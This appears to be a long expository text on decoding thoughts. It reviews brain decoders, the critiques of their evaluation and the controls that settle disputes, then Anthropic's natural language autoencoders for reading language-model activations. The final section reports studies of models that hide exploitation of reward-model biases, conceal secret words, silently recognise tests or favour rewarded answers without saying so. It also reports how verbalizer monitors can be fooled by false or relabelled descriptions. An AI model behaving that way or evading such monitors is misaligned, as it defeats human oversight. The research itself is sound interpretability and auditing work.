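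This reply concedes that the decoder does not read a meaning that was already legible in the signal. Rainey (2024), in *Rights and Wrongs in Talk of Mind-Reading Technology*, raises this point as an objection to the story decoder of Tang, Huth and colleagues, arguing that it labels brain responses without recovering their meaning. The decoder relies on a language model, which links words by how they occur together, whereas people have reasons for what they say. Someone who says "It's cold" may be asking for the window to be closed, and a listener understands this from the situation. Rainey also points out that the language model had been trained on other episodes of the podcasts used in the test, and that their shared style makes the words easier to predict.

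Decoded text conveys some of the meaning to human readers. Tang and colleagues reported that people who saw only the decoded text could answer 9 of 16 comprehension questions about a story. This is compatible with Rainey's objection, because the brain data helped to select the words, but their meaning came from English, which the readers already understood.

The reply also implies that a decoder can distinguish only what its training examples distinguished. If nobody has labelled examples of believing, doubting and imagining, the decoder will print "water in a glass" in all three cases. The decoder may also rely on a signal that merely accompanies the thought, like the locust's unused wing signals.

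A decoder can still do more than look up items in a list, as another of Dennett's examples helps to explain. Nine light bulbs in a row, each on or off, have 2⁹ = 512 patterns, enough for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow ordinary binary notation, someone who learns the value of each bulb can read every number. If someone assigns the patterns at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but an observer has to learn each pattern separately. After learning 500 of them she has 12 left, which could match the remaining 12 numbers in

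12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600

ways.

If the brain's code were like the random one, a decoder would fail on everything outside its training set. Decoders succeed with new photographs and videos, so the code must be more orderly. Similar things tend to produce similar responses, which lets a model fill the gaps between its examples. This regularity makes part of the code learnable, but it doesn't establish that the brain has a grammar of the kind Fodor proposed.

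### One code for different brains

A code can be orderly and still differ from person to person. Pinneo's EEG templates were useless for another speaker, and the story decoder did little better than chance when researchers trained it on other people's data. A finding about raw fMRI data partly explains this. In *The Pictorial Cortex*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that one person's responses to different pictures were more alike than two people's responses to the same picture. It would therefore be easier to tell from raw scans who the person was than what they were looking at.

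In 2011 James Haxby and colleagues showed that much of this difference can be removed. They called their method hyperalignment, and two imaginary people with two voxels each are enough to explain it. The numbers below are responses above or below each voxel's average:

| Picture | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 3, 1 | −1, 3 |
| Dog | 1, 3 | −3, 1 |
| House | 2, −1 | 1, 2 |

If researchers use Anna's responses as a dictionary for Ben, they will mistake his response to the bicycle for a response to the dog, because it is 2 units from Anna's response to the dog and about 4.5 units from her response to the bicycle. But the distances between responses to different pictures are the same in both people. For example, the responses to the bicycle and the dog are √8 ≈ 2.8 units apart in each person.

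Anna's responses become Ben's if you swap the two numbers and then change the sign of the first. On a graph, this is a quarter turn. A researcher who had recorded Ben's responses only to the bicycle and the dog could work out this rule and predict his response to the house.

Haxby and colleagues did this with many voxels and 21 people, who watched the film *Raiders of the Lost Ark* in a scanner. For each person, they found the rotation that best matched that person's responses to everyone else's. Some also looked at pictures of faces and objects. With the rotations learned from the film, a classifier trained on other people's data recognised the kind of picture a person was seeing about as well as one trained on that person's own data. The relations between responses to different things were much more alike across these people than the responses themselves.

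In 2025 Tang and Huth reported using a similar approach to adapt their story decoder to a new person with about an hour of scanning. The person could even watch silent films during the scan instead of listening to stories. The decoded text was less accurate than text from a decoder trained at length on that person, but it often conveyed the gist.

### New people with little or no data

Image decoders now also need far less data from each new person. In *StableMind*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted a model trained on other people, using one hour of a new person's scans, about 2.5% of the usual amount. To keep the model from fitting chance patterns in so little data, they combined the new person's mapping with an average of the mappings learned from the others. They also blurred some of the training photographs, because an hour of scans gives unreliable evidence of fine detail. Averaged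 over four people, the model picked the right photograph for a recording 84% of the time and the right recording for a photograph 82%.

Huo and colleagues went further. They combined four collections of scans, covering 219 people, and reconstructed pictures for people whose data they had left out of the training. Their model is designed to separate the part of each response that comes from the picture from the parts that come from the person, the experiment and the particular viewing. For a new person, it estimates how the response might have looked in people it was trained on, extracts the picture's part from each estimate and averages the results.

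They then compared each reconstruction with the photograph the person had seen and with another one. The reconstruction was closer in content to the right photograph 71.2% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Three earlier methods, retrained on the same data, scored between 56.5% and 60.6%. A decoder would also score 71.2% if it knew the answer in 42.4% of cases and tossed a coin in the others:

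0.424 + 0.576 × 0.5 = 0.712.

The result ranged from 61.8% in one collection to 77.5% in the best. Brain-IT, which also used the best collection, scored 93% on a similar test after one hour of the new person's data, so that hour still makes a large difference. Training on more people may not replace it, because the scores in Huo and colleagues' study rose most steeply between 10 and 25 people and had begun to level off by 150.

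Other groups still fit their decoders to each person. In *NEURONS++*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eight people and then adapted it separately to each person they tested, because they found fMRI responses to be "highly subject- and dataset-dependent".

### One brain on different days

The code can also change within a single brain. The activity that goes with a stimulus or task can change over days or weeks although the animal behaves as before, which neuroscientists call representational drift. In 2017 Laura Driscoll and colleagues reported that cells in the parietal cortex of mice gradually changed their role in a maze task the mice had already mastered. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues described drift in a part of the mouse brain that handles smell. A classifier they trained to recognise odours from the cells' activity on one day did little better than chance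 when tested 32 days later. Smelling the same odour every day slowed the drift.

Some apparent drift may come from shifting electrodes or small changes in behaviour, and drift is faster in some parts of the brain than in others. The relations between responses can also be more stable than the cells that produce them. In 2020 Juan Gallego and colleagues recorded from the brains of monkeys that repeated the same reaching movements for up to two years. Individual cells changed or disappeared from the recordings, but the researchers could align the overall patterns from different days, much as Haxby had aligned patterns from different people. Once the patterns were aligned, a decoder trained on one day worked on others.

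Drift is less of a problem for fMRI because each voxel averages over many cells, so changes in some of them can cancel out. The volunteers whose scans were used to build the best image decoders were scanned repeatedly over most of a year, and one decoder could work for all of a person's sessions. But researchers usually rescale the data from each session first, which removes some of the slow change. Huo and colleagues note that even within a session, a person's response to the same picture varies with attention and other conditions.

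### What people share

The same thought takes different forms in raw recordings from different people, contrary to the assumption behind direct reading. For things that people see or hear, the forms are partly shared once the recordings are aligned. Different brains organize their responses to kinds of objects in similar ways, and to some extent their responses to the layout of a scene and the events of a story. An hour of data from a new person is usually enough for a decoder to use these similarities. Without any data from that person, a decoder can recover something about the content of a picture, but not reliably.

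The shared part may be much smaller for private thoughts. To align two brains, researchers need both to have responded to the same thing, or at least labelled examples from each. A film works because everybody sees the same scenes. The woman with the glass may be thinking that her son poured the water for her, and remembering the last time he did. A decoder built on other people might recognise a glass or a boy, but it could not learn from them which boy he is or what she remembers about him. Nobody has yet tested how far alignment extends to such memories and beliefs.

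## Whether the output comes from the brain or from the decoder

A decoder with a strong prior can produce a fluent sentence or a sharp picture even if the brain data has no effect on its output. The data did have an effect when the prior turned a thought of "bead" into "bread", because it still affected the odds of each word. So researchers who agree that brain signals carry information about thoughts can still disagree about how much of it reaches a decoder's output. Most of their arguments have been about sentences decoded from EEG and pictures decoded from fMRI.

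### Sentences from noise

In 2022 Zhenhailong Wang and Heng Ji reported that they had produced open-vocabulary text from the EEG of people who were reading, and other groups built on their method. *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (Jo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested it. The recordings came from ZuCo, a public collection in which people read film reviews and Wikipedia sentences while a camera tracked their eyes, which lets researchers cut the EEG into one piece per word. A neural network converts the pieces into input for a language model, which writes the sentence.

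Jo and colleagues trained one copy of the system on EEG and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. They scored the output with BLEU-1, which is roughly the percentage of its words that also occur in the correct sentence. These are the results with a language model called BART:

| Trained on | Tested on | Score when writing unaided | Score when given the true previous words |
|---|---|---|---|
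| EEG | EEG | 13.7 | 39.3 |
| EEG | Noise | 13.9 | 39.3 |
| Noise | EEG | 14.1 | 39.7 |
| Noise | Noise | 14.2 | 39.7 |

The copy trained on noise did at least as well as the copy trained on EEG. With another language model, T5, the score was 16.6 when training and testing both used EEG and 15.5 when both used noise, a small difference that could easily be chance.

Earlier studies that reported scores like those in the last column used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct words up to each point and only has to guess the next one. This is a normal way to train a language model, but a paralysed person who wants to say something can't supply the correct words first. Jo and colleagues say teacher forcing raises scores at least threefold, but in their tables the increase ranges from 2.6 to 4.6 times, depending on the language model.

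One test sentence described a film as not particularly good but not monstrous either. Without the true previous words, the system using EEG produced "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946," and the copy using noise wrote that "he" was educated at the University of Virginia. When both received the true previous words, they produced an identical garbled line about a bad movie.

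These results show that the models were not using any traces of a sentence in the EEG, and that the usual scores could not reveal this. They don't rule out that EEG contains such traces.

### Better recordings or a better model

In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the ZuCo dataset and could not distinguish the models' scores on EEG from their scores on noise. They think the recordings are at fault, because EEG changes from hour to hour and ZuCo does not repeat sentences across sessions, so a model can't learn which parts of the signal recur.

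They therefore recorded a new dataset. Seven volunteers did five days of meditation training, and the two who then did best on an attention test continued. Over eight days, these two wore 128-electrode caps while they read Chinese sentences word by word and silently repeated each sentence from memory. Over the last four days, they went through 252 sentences 16 times.

The researchers also gave the models an easier task than writing out sentences, which was to predict the list of numbers a language model uses to represent each sentence. The best correlation between the predicted and actual lists was 0.17 with EEG and 0.07 with noise. When the models had to write the sentences out, they scored no better with EEG than with noise.

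This is some evidence that the EEG carried information about the sentences. But the scaling tests used new recordings of sentences that also occurred in training, and training on additional sentences did not help, so the result is closer to recognising a familiar sentence than to decoding a new one. Comparing real EEG with noise is also a lenient test, because noise lacks the slow drift that produced false successes in the Karlsruhe word blocks. Pairing real EEG with the wrong sentences would have been a stricter test.

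Zhang, Bao and colleagues also measured how similar one person's recordings were to each other. Recordings from different days were 18.3% similar when the sentence was the same and 17.7% similar when it was different. For recordings made close together in time, the figures were 21.7% for the same sentence and 21.5% for different ones. Similarity therefore depended far more on when the recordings were made than on the sentence. Assuming that performance keeps rising linearly, they estimate that a model would need about 700 repetitions of each sentence to match EEG to text as closely as existing models match translations of a sentence to each other. At four repetitions a day, this would take 175 days.

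Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, used the same ZuCo recordings but changed the model and the scoring. They found that an older model, when generating text unaided, produced the same sentence whatever the input. Scored by the standard method, it still had the highest BLEU-1 score of the three models they compared, 11.9% against 9.0% for their own, because English sentences often share common words.

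Their model first estimates four properties of the sentence from the EEG: its topic, its length, how surprising its words are and whether its tone is neutral. A language model then writes a sentence from these estimates and the EEG. The system produced gibberish when it was given noise instead of EEG. Its output from real EEG was closer to the right sentence than to 23 others 16.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing.

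So this model does respond to its input, but it recovered only 2.7% of the words that carry meaning. Topic may explain part of the 16.2%. There were only two topics, film reviews and factual text, and the model identified the right one 83.5% of the time. If they were equally common, about 12 of the 24 candidates would share the right topic, and knowing the topic alone would give a score of

0.835 ÷ 12 ≈ 7%.

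Length and tone would narrow the choice further. The gibberish is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model could learn to tell EEG from noise without learning much about sentences.

The evidence for MEG is better. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025) describes a decoder that did significantly better than every random baseline, including noise with the same average and spread as the real recordings. Meta's typing decoder also depends on the brain signal, since its accuracy fell sharply when researchers replaced the recordings with artificial data.

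### Pictures from shuffled scans

Image decoders raise the same suspicion, because an image generator can draw something realistic from almost any input. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) re-ran two well-known decoders, Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto's Stable Diffusion method and Brain-Diffuser. Both had used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of scans that Brain-IT and MindEye2 also use. On those scans, both still captured what the pictures were about, although Takagi and Nishimoto's method did slightly worse than its published results.

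The team then tested the two decoders on a second collection, Deeprecon, which includes simple geometric shapes and test photographs from categories absent from the training set. The decoders still produced realistic pictures, even when the original was a plain shape, but the pictures resembled the originals much less. An older method, iCNN, which adjusts an image until its features match those predicted from brain activity, worked on both collections. The comparison was not entirely neutral, because iCNN and Deeprecon come from the critics' own laboratory, but the other tests do not depend on it.

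One reason for the failure was that the Natural Scenes Dataset lacked variety. Its many thousands of photographs fell into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, airplanes and tennis, and many test photographs closely resembled ones in the training set. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a whole group, such as skiing, out of training, the decoder often failed to place any test picture from that group correctly, though guessing among 40 groups would be right 2.5% of the time.

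A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a decoder describes pictures by three features: wheels, fur and stripes. Its training pictures are all bicycles (1, 0, 0) or dogs (0, 1, 0). A standard linear decoder can only predict weighted sums of the descriptions it trained on:

a × (1, 0, 0) + b × (0, 1, 0) = (a, b, 0).

The last number is always 0, so the decoder can never predict stripes. If the person sees a zebra (0, 1, 1), the closest description the decoder can give is the dog's, and the generator will draw a convincing dog. Shirakawa and colleagues call this "output dimension collapse". Scans of more kinds of picture would fix it, but more scans of bicycles and dogs would not. In their simulations, the number of kinds needed grew only in proportion to the number of features, so this fix may be practical.

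They also tested what happens without usable brain data. They shuffled each voxel's readings separately among the test pictures, so that each artificial scan mixed values from many pictures. Then, as Takagi and Nishimoto had done, they generated five pictures per scan and showed the one most similar to the original. Some of the results were convincing. Picking the best of five by comparing them with the original adds information that the brain did not supply. The team showed examples but gave no success rate, so we know that this procedure can mislead, but not how often.

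In a last check, the researchers gave the generators a picture's true features instead of features decoded from the brain. Both methods returned pictures that were similar in meaning to the original but looked different. So even perfect decoding of those features would not have reproduced the picture.

### How far a category can go

Many studies score a decoder by checking whether its output is closer to the right picture than to one wrong picture. This test can hide the failures just described. A decoder that can identify only which of ten equally common categories a picture belongs to will pass about 95% of these comparisons. If the same decoder has to find the right picture among 100, with 10 in each category, it can narrow the choice to 10 but has to pick among those at random, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If all the candidates come from one category, it does no better than chance.

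With 40 equal groups and a large test set, a decoder that identified only the group would win nearly 99% of pairwise comparisons, more than Brain-IT's 96.4%. The real groups differ in size, and Brain-IT's pixel scores suggest that it also recovers some of the layout. But its pairwise score alone can't show that it recovers more than the group.

Pairwise scores can be misleading because the output only has to be slightly more like the right picture than like the alternative. In the tests that left out a whole group, these scores often stayed above 50% although the decoder never identified the group.

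### Why realism stopped being evidence

People used to have good reason to trust a realistic reconstruction. Realistic pictures were hard to make from brain data, and a decoder that had really captured what someone saw would be expected to produce one. By Bayes' rule,

p(faithful | realistic) = p(realistic | faithful) × p(faithful) ÷ p(realistic).

When realistic pictures were rare, the last term was small, so realism was strong evidence that a picture was faithful to what the person saw. Shirakawa and colleagues point out that image generators have made realistic pictures common. The last term is now close to 1, so a picture's realism hardly changes the probability that it is faithful.

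*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) expresses this as the ratio of how often a result appears when the output carries information from the brain to how often it appears when the output does not. The last two rows below use the paper's illustrative figures. The 1% in the first row and the 20% starting probability are round numbers for comparison.

| Result | If the output is genuine | If it is not | Ratio | Probability that it is genuine, starting from 20% |
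|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic picture, before image generators | 95% | 1% | 95 | 96% |
| Realistic picture, now | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| Correct choice among 100 pictures | 90% | 1% | 90 | 96% |

The last row assumes that a decoder without genuine information is right only by chance. If such a decoder can identify the category, as in the example above, it will be right 10% of the time. The ratio then falls to 9 and the final probability to 69%. The test would be much stronger if all the candidates came from the same category.

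Kamitani and Shirakawa use "phantom evidence" for the difference between how surprising a match seems and how surprising it is. A viewer may feel that the decoder hit on one picture out of a million. If it only ever draws 50 kinds of picture, each equally often, it will draw the right kind 2% of the time without any brain data. The best of 5 attempts will include the right kind

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

of the time, and the best of 35 about half the time. Higher resolution makes the match feel more impressive, but it adds no evidence. Processing after the scan can make better use of the recording, but it can't add information about what this person saw on this occasion.

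Shirakawa and colleagues' argument is about whether a generated image is evidence of what a person saw. They accept that the image may still be a good way to illustrate the meaning a decoder has recovered, even if it isn't a faithful copy. A picture of a generic giraffe shows that the decoder found "giraffe", but it misleads people if they take the trees behind the giraffe as part of what the person saw.

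### Imagined pictures

The generator has to supply more of the picture when the brain signal is weak, so this risk is greatest when people only imagine something. In their review of mental imagery, Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how much of a decoder's score depends on the brain data. Researchers would rerun the finished decoder with brain data from a different trial and see how far the score falls.

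Suppose a decoder wins 80% of pairwise comparisons, where guessing would win 50%. Given brain data from a trial in another category instead, it wins 50%, so the whole 30-point advantage depends on the brain data. Given brain data from a different picture in the same category, it still wins 75%, so only 5 of the 30 points depend on the particular picture and the other 25 depend on its category. Zhang and colleagues have not yet validated this measure on independent data.

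The builders of MIRAGE, the decoder designed for imagined pictures, used a similar control. Human judges chose between its output for the right scan and a picture that the same decoder had made from a randomly selected brain pattern. Both pictures were equally polished, so realism could not decide the matter. Zhang and colleagues compiled the following results from two studies that used this kind of test:

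| Decoder | Pictures seen | Pictures imagined |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| MindEye1 | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| MindEye2 | 83.1% | 57.0% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| iCNN | 74.5% | 66.2% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.6% | 52.9% |

Takagi and Nishimoto's method did no better than chance, even for pictures people were looking at. Brain-Diffuser, which Shirakawa and colleagues had also criticised, clearly used the brain data. Both findings are compatible with the criticism, since a decoder can get the category from the brain and most of the detail from its prior.

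The scores do not settle how much detail the better decoders recovered. The imagery test had 18 items in three sets of six: simple shapes, complex scenes and single words. If the alternatives came from all three sets, a decoder that knew only the set would beat the 12 items in the other sets and, on average, half of the other 5 in its own. It would therefore win

(12 + 2.5) ÷ 17 ≈ 85%

of comparisons, more than MIRAGE did. Alternatives from within a set would make this test more informative.

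### Controls that settle a case

Most of the dispute over a particular decoder could be settled by a few controls:

- Replace the brain data and run everything again, including any selection of results. Noise is the easiest control to pass. Data from another trial is stricter, and data from a similar picture or sentence is stricter still.
- Test categories that were absent from training. The images should preferably also be missing from the public collections on which image generators train.
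- Use many candidates, including some that closely resemble the right one, and report how the researchers chose them.
- Decide in advance how many outputs to generate, and show one at random instead of the best.
- Never give a text decoder the true previous words.
- Score the output with a measure that the decoder was not built to maximise. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe pictures that looked quite different from the originals but won about 75% of comparisons on the very features used to make them. By pixel correlation, they were near chance.

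Few studies report all of this. Zhang and colleagues drew up a similar list of ten items and checked ten studies of mental imagery against it. None reported every item in a form a reader could check. One fully reported a control for missing brain data, and five partly reported one. None reported how much the training and test pictures overlapped. Several were older than the criticisms, and an unreported check does not make a result wrong.

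Some results pass the hardest of these tests. Kendrick Kay's encoding model could pick a new photograph from 1,000 candidates without an image generator that could have supplied the answer. In 2008 Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues trained decoders on 400 random patterns of 10 by 10 light and dark squares, then reconstructed crosses and letters that had not been in the training set. There are 2¹⁰⁰ such patterns, or about 10³⁰, so the decoders could not have been choosing from a short list. The method worked because separate decoders estimated the contrast at each place in the pattern, and the team could combine those estimates to form new patterns.

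For imagined pictures, the nearest equivalent is a 2019 iCNN experiment. Three people imagined simple coloured shapes they had memorised, although the decoder had been trained only on natural photographs. Human judges matched the output to the right shape 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Comparing pixels gave the right match only 52% of the time. When the same people imagined photographs, the reconstructions were poor.

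## Translating a language model's activations into sentences

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, announced a method for "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) likens a model's activations to neural activity in the brain and says they encode Claude's thoughts. Specialists had to interpret the output of earlier tools, but Anthropic says the new method "does speak for itself—literally". Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can try the method on several open models, tells visitors they can read "a model's internal thoughts in plain English".

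Because a trained language model writes the sentences and can add things of its own, the method is a kind of decoding, even though it sounds like direct reading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) trace the talk of "thoughts" in news coverage to the announcement and find the technical paper much more carefully worded.

### A round trip through English

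A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer computes an activation, which is usually thousands of numbers long. The technical paper, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describes how a natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns one such list into English. It uses three copies of the same language model:

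1. The **target model** is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. It processes a text, and the researchers copy one activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The **activation verbalizer** receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt that asks for a description. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The **activation reconstructor** receives only the description and computes a new list of numbers from it.

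The researchers reward the verbalizer when the activation rebuilt from its description comes close to the original, because nobody knows the correct descriptions they would need to train it on examples. At the same time, they train the reconstructor to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions.

The score for the round trip is

1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average activation),

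where the errors are average squared distances. Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the target model produces (3, 1) for a text about bicycles and (1, 3) for a text about dogs. The average is (2, 2), which misses each of them by 1² + 1² = 2. If the reconstructor turns the two descriptions into (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), it misses each by 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the score is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Anthropic's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

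A plain copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations. This first stage gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's output close to the style of the summaries. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the score kept rising.

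### Why a good rebuild need not mean a true description

The verbalizer could write "dog" for the text about bicycles and "bicycle" for the text about dogs. If the reconstructor has learned the same swap, it still produces (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and the score is still 0.75. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that the score stays the same under any consistent relabelling that the reconstructor can undo. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a person will take the right meaning from the text.

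Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was not relying on particular words or their order. But a swap of meanings would survive translation. If "dog" stood for a bicycle, "chien" would too. A reader can notice such a swap in claims about the text by checking the text, but claims about what the model intends are much harder to check.

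A description can also be partly right. Šekrst and Geld imagine one that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, and someone replaced the claim about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the description would explain the activation wrongly but still identify it, so its score would hardly change.

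*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the summer of 2026, tested how well false descriptions can do. The researchers trained two NLAs for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the first stage of training, one learned from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Claude then judged how many of the resulting claims were true of the text:

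| | Usual summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild score after the first stage | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Rebuild score at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after the first stage | 21% | 0.08% |
| True claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false summaries eventually scored almost as high as the ordinary NLA, though more than 99% of its claims were still wrong. Even the ordinary NLA became less truthful as its score improved. One likely reason is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when it made up the rest. An NLA trained only on the passage about the last word reached 0.67, so most of the score may depend on that passage.

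Training removed material that did not help reconstruct the activations. When Claude ended every summary with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the verbalizer dropped the sentence within the first 100 of 780 training steps. A false statement related to the text can still help the reconstructor, so training does not remove it in the same way.

These were small NLAs trained on little data. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better. Its claims were correct 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named people or things, and 24% for details. But its rebuild score of 0.61 was lower than that of either small NLA.

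### Asking questions of an activation

With other methods, the researcher starts with a question about the activation. One of these, Patchscopes, published in 2024, needs no training (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). The researcher copies an activation into a model while the model is processing a different prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets it finish the sentence. If the activation came from a text about the Eiffel Tower, the model might add "Paris".

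An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million training examples. Some were questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation. The researchers knew the right answer in every case, so they could reward correct answers instead of accurate reconstructions of the activations. However, they could train only on questions whose answers they already knew.

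Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on harder tasks. Another group had trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In a different test, where models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

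Researchers can ask an oracle about exactly what interests them, but the oracle may guess the answer from the question. For example, an oracle asked whether a model identifies its user as Russian might say yes because the question suggests it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their own oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, made up an explanation about memorable brand names. An NLA receives only a general request for a description, so if it mentions Russian, that is better evidence than an oracle's yes.

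### Descriptions that led somewhere

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, and nobody knew why. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. In five conversations that each switched to a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

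The NLA descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is some of the best evidence for NLAs, because the researchers could check their suspicion without relying on the descriptions.

Editing a description can also change what the model does. When Opus 4.6 receives the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to complete the couplet, it normally ends the next line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers used the difference:

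new activation = original activation + strength × (edited rebuild − unedited rebuild).

At high enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

Adding "mouse" to an activation might make the model more likely to write "mouse" anywhere. To avoid this problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers then edited the description of the activation so that even numbers earned a penalty. Odd answers became more common, and the effect was larger than when they changed the activation in a random direction.

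The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version. Šekrst and Geld accept that editing the activation affected the answer, but they argue that the activation might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

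In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead took models trained to conceal a word and subtracted the original model's activations from theirs. A verbalizer given the difference named the concealed word for most of the models. The subtraction removes much of what the two models have in common, so less of the description can come from the prompt.

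### Signs that a model recognises a test

Companies test models before releasing them, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Anthropic used NLAs to look for cases where a model suspected one but didn't write that it did.

For each conversation, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had a language model grade their descriptions. They counted the conversation as showing awareness of a test if any description indicated it. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was 16% on a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, although the model never wrote that it suspected anything. In ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share them, the rate was below 1%.

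The ordinary conversations are a useful control because they show that the verbalizer writes about tests only for some inputs. In a separate set of 50 programming sessions by Anthropic's staff, the method picked out two, and both were about designing tests.

The 26% is easy to misread. If each description independently had a 0.6% chance of counting, then

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

of problems would contain at least one. Real descriptions from one conversation are not independent, but even a high figure is compatible with the theme coming up rarely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the percentage does not measure how strongly a model suspects a test, and they use it only to compare conditions.

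Those comparisons came out as expected. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same in all of them. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations towards awareness of a test and fell when they pushed them away from it. One exception was a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, where the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the NLA detected them, apparently because the 50 randomly chosen tokens usually included none of the relevant passage.

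The activations therefore differ between tests and ordinary use, and the descriptions reflect this difference. It is less clear that the difference comes from a belief about being tested. Some descriptions for SWE-bench mentioned the benchmark's format by name, and Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation that responded only to artificial wording or a familiar layout would pass the same checks. If the model only recognises the format, that may be enough to worry a company that wants realistic tests, but it is a weaker finding than Anthropic's wording suggests.

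### Finding a planted motive

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit most of these biases and to hide this.

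An AI agent acting as auditor had to find what caused the odd behaviour. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, it asked the model for a recipe, noticed that the recipe included chocolate, and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models.

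This is a clear improvement, although at least 85% of the audits still failed. The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but never their common cause. The auditor did well without an NLA when it could search the documents from the model's first stage of training.

The source of the successful descriptions is also uncertain. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained traces of the fictitious study. It may have drawn partly on these, rather than on the activation, when it wrote about biased reward models. The descriptions are useful to an auditor either way, but they show that the verbalizer read the activation only if the information came from there. Giving the same verbalizer activations from an unmodified model would help to separate the two sources.

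### Invented details

Anthropic acknowledges that NLA descriptions contain false claims. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. Deleting a true claim from a description made the rebuilt activation less accurate than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

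The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes. They give more weight to a claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens, which is more often true, and try to confirm it by other methods. Cost limits this kind of checking. A description takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take about

10,000 × 500 = 5 million

tokens.

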